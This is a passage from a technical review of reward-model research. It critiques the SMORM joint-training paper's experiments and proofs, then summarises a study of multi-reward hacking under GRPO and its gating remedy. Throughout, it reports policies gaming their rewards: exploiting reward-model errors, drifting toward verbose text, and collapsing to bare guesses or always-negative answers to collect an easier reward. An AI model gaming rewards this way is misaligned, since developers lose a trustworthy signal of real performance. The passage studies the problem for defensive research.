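The amount of training data may explain this. The OOD reward models were trained on about four times as many comparisons as the in-distribution ones, and those comparisons may also have been of better quality. Gao and colleagues found that four times as much data substantially improves the gold score. To measure how much unfamiliar prompts hurt performance, Zhang and colleagues would have needed training sets of equal size and similar quality. Their claim that existing methods struggle in "more challenging"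 OOD settings rests mainly on comparisons with SMORM within the OOD runs, not on a measured loss from the shift.

Results with larger reward models weaken the claim further. When Zhang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward models, neither the plain BT model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. SMORM still obtained higher gold scores, and its lead over GRM was larger than in the in-distribution runs. This is evidence that SMORM gives better rewards, but not that it prevents collapse, since neither baseline collapsed. The policy had only 2 billion parameters, so the experiment does not cover a large policy with a large reward model.

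The in-distribution result is also less well controlled. In that setting, HelpSteer2's answers were mostly new text, so SMORM trained on about 20,000 rated answers that the plain model lacked, in addition to the 40,000 answers in the comparisons. Some of its lead could come from the extra data.

### Two shifts at once

The OOD experiment changes the source of the preference labels as well as the prompts, because the proxies learned from Skywork80K's labels and the gold model learned from Unified-Feedback's. Suppose Skywork's labels favour a short, direct reply to a certain kind of question and Unified-Feedback's favour a long, friendly one. A reward model that had learned Skywork's preference perfectly and generalised it correctly to the new prompts would still lose gold score.

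SMORM's advantage therefore has two possible explanations. The ratings may have given the network features that remain useful on new prompts, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it, or they may have moved the BT score closer to the particular preferences of Unified-Feedback's annotators. Both would raise the gold score, but a developer would value the first much more.

Gao and colleagues' method could separate the effect of new prompts and answers from the effect of different preferences. If the gold model relabelled the Skywork pairs before training, the proxies and the gold score would follow the same preferences, and only the prompts and answers would differ. Alternatively, Zhang and colleagues could have kept the original labels and scored the policies with a second gold model as well, one trained on Skywork-style preferences but reliable on Unified-Feedback prompts. If SMORM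 led under both gold models, a difference in preferences would be an unlikely cause.

The experiment also lacks a control for the content of the ratings. SMORM trains the network on a second task, which can limit overfitting whatever the task is. GRM relies on a version of this idea. Training SMORM with the ratings shuffled among the answers, or with one overall rating instead of five, would show whether the improvement comes from separate information about correctness, coherence and the other attributes.

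### Which attributes the policies improved

To find out what the policies were exploiting, Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute head to rate answers from the OOD PPO runs. With the plain BT model as the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence declined. With SMORM-F, all five rose. They conclude that a score based only on chosen and rejected answers misses much of what makes an answer preferable.

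The first result fits the usual explanation that the policy learns to write impressive-looking text. The attribute head did not contribute to the plain model's reward, so the policy was not optimising for the attribute ratings. The second result is much weaker evidence. SMORM-F and the attribute head share a network, and if the theory behind SMORM is right, a high score from one implies a fairly high score from the other. A policy that exploited an error in the shared network could raise all five ratings without writing better answers. The gold score, which also rose in this run, is better evidence.

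The meaning of the verbosity rating is uncertain too. On HelpSteer2's scale, a higher rating means a longer answer. But in another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench to test a SMORM trained on Unified-Feedback comparisons, and its attribute head apparently gave higher verbosity scores to shorter answers. In the easy pairs, the right answer is longer, but its verbosity score was 0.30 lower on average. In the hard pairs, the right answer is shorter, and its score was 0.33 higher. If the head used for the PPO analysis did the same, rising verbosity scores under the plain BT model would mean that answers were getting shorter. Zhang and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the average number of words.

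### Policies compared by GPT-4o

In one test after PPO, Zhang and colleagues had the policies answer 500 randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4o, which has no connection to Unified-Feedback, scored each pair of answers from 1 to 10.

| Reward model's training data | SMORM-F against | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | Plain BT | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
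| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | Plain BT | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

These margins are large compared with the sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for 500 prompts. The percentages cannot come from one verdict per prompt, because 75.7% of 500 is not a whole number. They fit 1,000 verdicts, so GPT-4o probably judged every pair twice, perhaps once in each order to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first.

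However, the comparisons and the prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, so this was an in-distribution test. No outside judge evaluated the policies from the OOD runs, where the gold model's preferences are most doubtful. GPT-4o was also told twice to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal length. SMORM's win rates were about four points lower with the larger dataset, but the source of the ratings also changed.

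### Accuracy on unfamiliar preferences

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SMORM-F picks the preferred answer in the same two unfamiliar datasets that the GRM study used. They trained Gemma reward models on Unified-Feedback comparisons and took the ratings from HelpSteer2. The leads are in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Test set | SMORM-F | Lead over plain BT | Lead over GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
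| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 76.0% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | 83.2% | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench (OOD) | 73.4% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 72.9% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | 77.4% | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench (OOD) | 73.0% | 3.9 | 0.2 |

If attribute ratings mainly improved generalisation, SMORM-F's lead should be larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The lead is larger on HHH-Alignment, where SMORM-F reached 83.2% and GRM 79.6%. On MT-Bench, its lead over the plain BT model is slightly smaller than on familiar data, and with 400,000 comparisons it only tied with GRM at 73.4%, behind an ensemble of three BT models at 73.7%. So Zhang and colleagues' statement that SMORM-F consistently outperforms the other methods is not quite right.

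The lead over GRM also depends on which GRM figures are used. Zhang and colleagues list 75.1% for GRM on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 comparisons. The original GRM study reported 78.7% for a version trained on the same number, which is 1.3 points above SMORM-F, and the same 73.0% on MT-Bench. The results with the smaller dataset therefore do not clearly show that adding ratings transfers better than adding a text-prediction loss, which needs no ratings.

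SMORM also had extra data in this experiment, because the baselines trained without HelpSteer2. The restriction to shared answers applied only to the Skywork experiment. A BT model could have used HelpSteer2 too, by treating the higher-rated answer to each prompt as the preferred one. *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) explains that BT and regression models need data in different formats, so existing datasets did not allow a fair test of which approach is better.

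A preliminary experiment in Zhang and colleagues' appendix comes closer to a fair test. They averaged UltraFeedback's attribute ratings, derived comparisons from the averages and trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the same data in three ways. On RewardBench, the BT model scored 52.9%, the attribute model 50.0% and SMORM-F 56.4%. The comparisons contained no information beyond the ratings, so unless the gain is noise, it must come from combining the losses. But the BT and attribute models were hardly better than guessing, and combining the losses may help less when the models are better.

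The same appendix has results for a Llama model trained as in the OOD experiment, on Skywork80K and the overlapping HelpSteer2 answers. RewardBench accuracy was 65.8% for the plain BT model, 69.6% for SMORM-F and 66.8% for SMORM-M. With the same training text, adding the ratings improved the BT head by almost four points, but averaging in the attribute head's predictions lost most of that gain. For someone with a few ratings of moderate quality, the result suggests training on them but scoring with the BT head alone.

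### RewardBench and the 70-billion-parameter model

Zhang and colleagues' larger set of RewardBench results covers two networks and two amounts of data. The third column shows the best of eight single-score baselines, four of which are versions of GRM.

| Network and data | Plain BT | Best single-score baseline | SMORM-F | Attributes only | SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
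| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 68.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |

SMORM-F has the highest average among the single-score models in every row, but leads the next best by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gains over the plain BT model are larger and vary by category. With Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1% on safety and from 37.5% to 44.1% on difficult chat pairs, which is still worse than guessing. On reasoning, one version of GRM scored 77.0% and SMORM-F only 62.7%.

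Joint training improved the attribute head more than the BT head in all four rows. With Gemma, the attribute head was still clearly worse than SMORM-F, and with UltraFeedback's ratings it was also worse than an ordinary BT model. With Mistral, it became slightly better than SMORM-F, so a developer cannot assume that one scoring mode is best for every network.

On RM-Bench, joint training raised the attribute score's accuracy by 2.3 to 12.4 points. The averages in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of individual attributes imply that the jointly trained model ranked about 76% of easy pairs, 69% of normal pairs and 56% of hard pairs correctly, up from 69%, 54% and 40% for the attribute-only model. The gains were about twice as large on normal and hard pairs, where length and formatting don't help, as on easy ones. On hard pairs, the average coherence gap changed from -0.28, which favoured the wrong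 answer, to +0.25. The comparisons seem to have taught the shared network to recognise better content, which improved the attribute head. This is good evidence that comparisons improve attribute predictions, which is one direction of the claimed complementarity, but it doesn't test whether ratings prevent reward hacking.

The most quoted result is that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperforms a 70-billion-parameter baseline on RewardBench, by 89.0% to 88.8%. The baseline is the multi-attribute model that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2. If every pair counted equally, the 0.2-point gap would be about six of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs, which is well within chance. The smaller model was better on both chat categories and worse on safety and reasoning. Matching a model ten times larger would still be an achievement, but joint training explains only part of it.

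For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the plain average of the attributes with a gating network like ArmoRM's, which sets the weights for each prompt. With the same network and data, the plain average scored 79.9%, so the gate is associated with about nine of the 89 points. They trained the gate on the 40,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, which the 70-billion-parameter model had not used, although both models used the same attribute ratings. Zhang and colleagues don't report an attribute-only model with the same gate, which would have shown how much joint training adds once the weights are good.

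An 8-billion-parameter SMORM trained on Skywork80K and HelpSteer2 scored 90.4%, matching the score reported for ArmoRM, which had 15.9 times as many training examples. The efficiency is impressive, although Skywork80K's comparisons may be higher quality than those in ArmoRM's larger collection.

The same table lists an average of 93.7% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which seems to be a formatting error. The other four numbers in the row, 92.0, 95.8, 87.1 and 91.5, do not average to 93.7. If 92.0 is instead the overall score, it matches the average of the remaining four as category scores, and another table in the paper also gives 92.0% for the model. Using 92.0% reduces Nemotron's lead over the 8-billion-parameter SMORM from 3.3 points to 1.6.

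Zhang and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2025, and the study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The proceedings entry lists two more authors, and its abstract still contains the claim that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter one.

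## What the joint-training proofs establish

In the SMORM preprint, Zhang and colleagues use one theorem to explain why joint training helps the BT head resist reward hacking, and a lemma and a second theorem to explain why it makes both heads more accurate.

### A lower bound on the attribute scores

Theorem 1 compares two outputs of SMORM for the same answer: the BT score $r_s$ and the plain average $r_m$ of the $K$ predicted attributes. It guarantees that for every prompt and answer

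$$r_m(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that are never negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high BT score ensures "a respectable level of fine-grained quality", even if the policy never uses the attribute head. That would explain why SMORM-F and SMORM-M performed about equally.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The hidden states have a maximum length $B$. This is realistic, because these networks rescale their final hidden states.
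- The gaps between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers vary in every direction, and so do the hidden states of the rated answers.
- The attribute head favours chosen over rejected answers on average. If $\mu_S$ is the mean gap between their hidden states and $\bar w_M$ is the average of the attribute head's weight vectors, this means $\mu_S^\top \bar w_M \ge 0$.

The last assumption is plausible for most preference data, but it would fail on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the attribute-only model's average gaps added up to -0.21.

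The assumption about variation is more doubtful. Any direction whose value depends only on the prompt has the same value for both answers, so the gap in that direction is always zero. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that hidden states have more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank, but that is a reason to expect it to fail, because the data do not vary along the extra dimensions.

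The proof begins by replacing the BT loss with a squared loss that asks every chosen answer to lead by exactly 1. The best BT weights are then $w_S = \Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S$, where $\Sigma_S$ is the second-moment matrix of the gaps (the average of each gap multiplied by its own transpose). The proof splits $\bar w_M$ into a multiple of $w_S$ and a remainder. The multiple is

$$c = \frac{\mu_S^\top \bar w_M}{\mu_S^\top \Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S}$$

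and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the remainder can subtract from the attribute average.

Zhang and colleagues justify the change of loss by claiming that it leaves the direction of the best weights unchanged. This is true if the gaps follow a normal distribution, but not in general. Suppose half the pairs differ only in correctness, and the correct answer wins 95% of the time. The other half differ only in length, and the longer answer wins 75% of the time. If each gap has size 1, the BT loss gives weights of 2.94 and 1.10, so correctness counts 2.7 times as much as length. The squared loss gives 0.9 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.8.

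The theorem's inequality still holds despite this mistake, because some version of it holds for any two linear scores on bounded hidden states. For any $c$, the difference $r_m - c\,r_s is a linear score, so it cannot fall below $-B\,\|\bar w_M - c\,w_S\|$. Even an attribute average that always moved opposite to the BT score would satisfy the inequality with a large enough $\varepsilon$. The theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the range of the scores, and the preprint gives no measured value for either constant.

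### A long answer that satisfies the bound

Suppose the hidden state has two components, quality and length, each with mean zero. Let the second-moment matrix be the identity and the mean gap between chosen and rejected answers be (0.3, 0.4), so annotators tend to prefer better and longer answers. The BT weights are then also (0.3, 0.4). Let the weights for the attribute average be (1, -0.2), which reward quality and slightly penalise length.

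All three assumptions hold if the hidden states have a maximum length of 5. The attribute head scores chosen answers $0.3 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.22$ higher on average, so $c = 0.22/0.25 = 0.88$. The remainder is (0.736, -0.552), which has length 0.92, so $\varepsilon = 5 \times 0.92 = 4.6$.

| Answer | Quality, length | BT score | Attribute average | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
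| Purely long | 0, 5 | 2.0 | -1.0 | -2.84 |
| Good, average length | 5, 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | -3.28 |
| Good and long | 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | -2.40 |

The bound holds for all three answers but does not rule out reward hacking. A policy choosing between the first two will pick the purely long one, although its attribute average is six points lower. Zhang and colleagues consider it desirable that a higher BT score implies a higher guaranteed minimum for the attribute average. The purely long answer does have the higher minimum of the two, so a higher minimum does not imply a higher average.

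No answer in this example could have a guaranteed minimum above zero. That would require a BT score above 5.2, but the highest possible score is 2.5. With an identity second-moment matrix, the minimum can exceed zero only if the angle between $w_S$ and $\bar w_M$ is less than 45 degrees, and here it is 64 degrees.

The example also shows that Theorem 1 cannot explain why SMORM-F and SMORM-M performed alike. SMORM-M would score the purely long answer at 0.5 and the good one at 3.25, which reverses SMORM-F's ranking even though every assumption holds.

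A sharper bound is possible because the hidden state has a limited norm, so when an answer's BT score is very high, the remainder can lower its attribute average only a little. In the example, any answer with a BT score above about 2.26 must have a positive attribute average. This would be reassuring if the policy could improve quality and length equally easily, but a policy that can only add length never gets past a BT score of 2, which is too low for the guarantee to apply.

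The stronger version of the theorem in the appendix is false. Its proof computes one constant for all the attributes together and divides it by $K$, but the correct divisor is $\sqrt{K}$. If five attributes all have the weights (1, -0.2), the constant is 10.3, and dividing it by five puts the purely long answer's minimum at -0.30, above its actual average of -1. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ instead gives a constant of 4.6 again.

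### Why the bound does not explain SMORM's advantage

The proof of Theorem 1 holds the hidden states fixed and finds the best weights for each head. SMORM's loss then separates into two independent problems, so training the heads together gives exactly the same weights as training them separately. The theorem therefore applies equally to a plain BT model with an attribute head fitted later to its frozen hidden states. It cannot show that joint training improves those states, which is how SMORM is supposed to work.

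Zhang and colleagues add that $c$ drops to zero without a trained attribute head. This follows only because they set the missing head's weights to zero, so it does not show that a plain BT score is less closely related to quality.

The SMORM paper also argues, when discussing RM-Bench, that the BT head progressively adjusts the attribute head until quality outweighs style. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this process, because it describes only the end of training. The argument also weights each attribute by its correlation with preference, whereas the theorem and SMORM-L use a plain average.

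Theorem 1 holds for unfamiliar prompts and answers as long as their hidden states stay within the maximum length. But it bounds the predicted attributes, and an error in the shared network can raise those predictions along with the BT score. The plain average also rewards verbosity and complexity, which Wang, Dong and colleagues left out of the score they used for PPO.

### From score errors to preference errors

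Lemma 1 connects the accuracy of individual scores to the accuracy of predicted preferences. The slope of the function $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so an error of $t$ in the score gap changes the predicted preference probability by no more than $t/4$. Zhang and colleagues then bound the error in the gap by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores.

This limit holds on average if the errors on the two answers are unrelated, but it can fail if the errors have opposite signs. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reward model overrates one by 1 and underrates the other by 1. The MSE is 1, so under the lemma the predicted probability should be off by at most 0.35. But the model gives the overrated answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred, when the true probability is 0.50, an error of 0.38. Replacing $\sqrt{2}$ with 2 corrects the lemma.

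A bigger limitation is that the lemma derives accurate preferences from accurate scores, and the converse does not hold. The BT loss determines only score differences, so it does not directly control the accuracy of the scores themselves, which the lemma assumes.

### More labels and less variance

According to Theorem 2, joint training gives both heads a lower MSE than separate training would. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For example, if 100 labels measure a single parameter, each with a noise variance of 1, the information is 100 and the variance of the estimate is 1/100. Another 100 labels, each with a noise variance of 4, add 25 units of information and reduce the variance of the estimate to 1/125.

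A network has many parameters, so the information is a matrix. The ratings add

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sigma_{kk}}\,\nabla_\theta r_k(y_i)\,\nabla_\theta r_k(y_i)^\top$$

where $\sigma_{kk}$ is the noise variance of attribute $k$ and the gradient $\nabla_\theta r_k$ records how the prediction changes with each parameter $\theta$. Each term adds information in one direction of parameter space and removes none in any other.

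Zhang and colleagues show that $\Delta$ adds information in the direction that matters for the BT score of a given answer, then wrongly conclude that it adds information in every direction. Suppose the score depends on two unknown weights, one on quality and one on length, and the comparisons give one unit of information about each. If the ratings add one unit about quality only, the variance of the score falls from 25 to 12.5 for the answer (5, 0) but stays at 25 for the purely long answer (0, 5). In this example, joint training doesn't improve the estimate for the answer that a policy is most likely to exploit.

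In a real network, $\Delta$ cannot cover every direction. The 106,810 separate ratings in HelpSteer2 can add information in at most that many independent directions. The smallest SMORM has about 2 billion parameters, so the ratings add no information in more than 99.99% of the directions. The comparisons also leave most directions undetermined, so the matrix inverse that the proof uses to compute the variance does not exist.

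It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that extra ratings should reduce the variance of scores that depend on parameters the ratings help to determine. Even this requires giving noisy labels less weight. If the second 100 labels in the single-parameter example had a noise variance of 25 and counted as much as the first 100, the variance of the estimate would rise from 0.01 to 0.065. SMORM uses equal weights by default, regardless of the noise in either set of labels.

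The formula for $\Delta$ also treats the errors in the five ratings as independent, but an annotator who misses a false claim will probably overrate both correctness and helpfulness. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five ratings would carry about as much information on an answer's overall quality as 1.09 independent ratings.

Any additional task that shares the network's parameters, including GRM's text prediction, adds information in the same way as attribute prediction. Zhang and colleagues believe that text prediction conflicts with reward modelling, but Theorem 2 doesn't explain why attribute prediction should help and text prediction should hurt.

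### The missing bias

The mean squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and label noise. Theorem 2 shows only that joint training reduces the variance, and it assumes that the bias is approximately zero, given enough training and a large enough model. But reward hacking often exploits bias, such as a consistent preference for long answers. If a reward model overrates such answers by 1 point and joint training halves the variance from 0.04 to 0.02, the error excluding label noise falls only from 1.04 to 1.02.

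The proof also assumes that one setting of the parameters is correct for the comparisons, the ratings and the test answers, and that training approaches it as the data grow. These assumptions exclude the harmful effects of distribution shift. In the OOD experiment, the comparisons, the ratings and the gold model's preferences came from three different sources. If preferences about brevity differ between these sources, no single setting is correct for all of them, and more labels from one source can strengthen a preference that is wrong for another. Theorem 2 therefore cannot explain robustness to unfamiliar preferences, or to unfamiliar prompts if the training data don't determine the correct scores on them.

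### A better explanation: which features get the credit

Joint training may still work because comparisons often do not show which property made an answer win, a reason the proofs leave out. Suppose every chosen answer in the training data exceeds the rejected one by 1 in both quality and length. A BT head can put all its weight on quality, put it all on length, or split it between them, with the same loss.

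The hidden states can determine how the head divides credit between quality and length, even when the training comparisons are the same. If they record only length, the purely long answer (0, 5) scores 5 and the good answer (5, 0) scores 0. If they record both properties equally strongly, gradient descent from zero weights splits the credit evenly, and both answers score 2.5. If they record quality twice as strongly as length, quality gets 80% of the credit, because its weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a number twice as large. The good answer then scores 4 and the long one scores 1.

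Attribute ratings could bring about such a change, since a network that ignores correctness will predict correctness ratings badly. HelpSteer2 is well suited to this because its verbosity ratings are almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, so length is a poor guide to quality among the rated answers. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is therefore strongest as the hypothesis that the ratings make the hidden states record correctness more strongly and more separately from style, and that the BT head relies more on correctness. This would help on unfamiliar prompts where length no longer indicates quality.

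Theorem 1's assumptions exclude this example, where ratings could help a lot, because quality and length never vary separately in the comparisons. If the comparisons did determine the weights and the hidden states already contained both properties, more ratings would not change the best BT head.

Under this hypothesis, adding more attribute ratings isn't automatically safer and could even do harm. Training a network to predict verbosity and complexity makes it encode style more strongly. If length becomes as prominent in the hidden states as quality, the BT head goes back to dividing the credit evenly between them.

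### Experiments that would test the hypothesis

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the closest existing test. They had annotators both rate and compare the same HelpSteer2 answers, then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the two kinds of label. A model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4%. An ordinary BT model scored 91.5% when trained from scratch and 92.7% when started from the helpfulness-only model.

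So ratings and comparisons can complement each other without separate attributes. One reason is that comparisons record smaller differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But helpfulness ratings already contain most of the information in correctness ratings, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on ratings and comparisons one after the other, not jointly. Their experiment also involved no policy optimisation, so it does not show whether five ratings protect better against reward hacking than one.

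Several changes to SMORM would test the hypothesis more directly:

| Experiment | Expected result if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|
| Replace the five ratings with one overall rating | The gold score under optimisation is lower than with five |
| Shuffle the sets of ratings among the answers | The advantage over a plain BT model disappears |
| Replace the ratings with irrelevant labels that a network can learn, such as the share of words beginning with "s" | The advantage disappears |
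| Use only the quality ratings, or only the style ratings | Quality ratings alone keep much of the advantage; style ratings alone do not |
| Fit new attribute heads to the frozen hidden states of SMORM and of a plain BT model | SMORM's states predict correctness better, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| Remove the direction that predicts correctness from the BT head's weights | SMORM loses more of its advantage than after removing a random direction |

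The irrelevant labels are necessary because shuffled ratings are unpredictable, so the attribute head may soon learn to output the average rating for every answer. After that, the extra task hardly affects the network. Irrelevant but learnable labels continue to affect it throughout training, so they are a better test of whether any second task would give the same benefit.

The single overall rating needs the same total loss weight as the five ratings it replaces. Otherwise, the experiment would also change how strongly the second task affects the network. Each reward model should then be used as the proxy in optimisation runs on unfamiliar prompts, with several random seeds. Training the reward models takes fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues report about 16 GPU hours for 40,000 comparisons, so training the five new variants with five seeds each would take about 400 GPU hours, excluding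 policy optimisation.

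## Optimising several rewards at once: training experiments and deployed models

In SMORM-F, the attribute ratings shape the reward model, but the policy still receives a single score. Many developers instead give the policy several rewards and add them up. A maths model, for example, may receive one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. This may protect against a flaw in one reward, since an answer that exploits it should still do badly on the others. But *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy may learn to collect an easier reward instead of the one that matters most, even if both measure exactly what they should.

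### When one reward is easier to earn

They study GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

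In the theoretical model there is one prompt, a primary reward such as correctness and an auxiliary reward such as brevity. Each reward is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between a quick guess, a worked solution and a useless answer that earns nothing:

| | Earns both rewards | Only brevity | Only correctness | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Worked solution | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

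The probability $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it does not earn both.

An aggregation rule $f$ is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged, as in a plain sum or average. Under any symmetric rule that pays more for one reward than for none, the guess has the higher expected total whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Its lead is

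$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a plain sum, the guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it earns 1.1 on average. The worked solution is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01. The policy therefore earns $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$ more by guessing, although a worked solution is about nine times as likely to be right.

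Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the policy did at the start. The proof uses the average update and ignores sampling noise. It also covers Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by $s$. The change can take about a million updates when $\eta = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and the policy rarely guesses at the start.

In one simulation with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the policy starts with 45% worked solutions and 5% guesses. The true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, so a worked solution is worth 0.83 and a guess 0.19. The average true reward rises while worked solutions replace useless answers, then falls towards 0.19 as guesses replace the worked solutions. Gao and colleagues' gold scores also rose and then fell, but here neither reward contains any error.

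Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values brevity and correctness equally, the guess is the better answer and the policy is not hacking the reward. It is reward hacking if $\rho$ times the true weight of correctness exceeds the true weight of brevity. Part of the problem is therefore ordinary misspecification, because an equally weighted sum does not match the priorities of a developer who cares mostly about correctness.

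Giving brevity a smaller weight may not fix this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation $s$, which can cancel the weight. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, none correct and two short. If brevity has a weight of 1, the short answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others -0.58. If the weight is 0.001, the standard deviation is also a thousand times smaller, so the advantages are the same. A small weight therefore does not weaken the push towards short answers on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. Dr.GRPO does not have this defect, and in the theoretical model it favours the worked solution whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is below $\rho$. The training runs used Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, so they did not test the simple alternative of combining it with a smaller brevity weight.

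### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The remedy in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trust-anchored gating (TAG), makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. With a correctness reward $R_P$ and a brevity reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$R_{TAG} = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an answer earns 1 if it is correct and short, 0.5 if it is correct and long, and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the guess now earns 0.10 on average and the worked solution 0.505. GRPO converges on the worked solution for any positive $\lambda$, as long as worked solutions sometimes succeed.

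Someone has to decide which reward is primary, and Li, Woo and colleagues automate that choice. They train a copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, then pick the reward that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. This picked correctness in all their settings, because the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. The method relies on shortcuts being very different from normal answers, as a nine-token guess or a program that exits immediately is.

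Flaws in learned reward models are less conspicuous. For instance, always omitting caveats can take a KL of only 2.3 per answer, or about 0.02 per token in a 100-token answer, whereas the correctness rewards moved the policy by at least 0.04 per token. Judged by KL, a reward model that overrates a confident tone might therefore look more trustworthy than a real test of correctness. The paper acknowledges that a small KL does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

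### Mathematics and coding runs

For the mathematics runs, the researchers trained Qwen models on hard problems for 500 steps without a KL penalty. One auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens, a goal a developer might have. The other was for any answer with a negative final number, which imitates a flaw in a grading program, since only about 5% of correct answers are negative. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that at least one of four sampled answers solves.

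| Reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative number: pass@4 | Negative number: share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
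| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a boxed number. Its single answers were right 20.7% of the time, and sampling four answers added almost nothing. TAG's single answers were 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone, but they were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.3%.

The starting model scored low, but its answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many of them were probably cut off. Under that limit, the guessing policy solved more problems than the starting model did. The brevity reward therefore kept the 4-billion-parameter model from learning most of what it could have, while the reward for negative numbers lowered its score below where it started.

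Taking the lower of the two rewards also failed. It gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it also gives none for a long correct one, so the policy gets no reward for reasoning until the reasoning is short. TAG avoids this by giving a long correct answer half the reward.

With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and the reward for negative numbers, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. A weight of 0.1 was safe for the larger model, so a developer cannot assume that a weight tuned for one model size will work for another. A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. The policies still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1. The paper tests no coefficient in between.

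Collapse can also come late in training. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an equally weighted sum of rewards matched the correctness-only run for most of its training, then fell to 4.4% accuracy on single answers, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the collapse.

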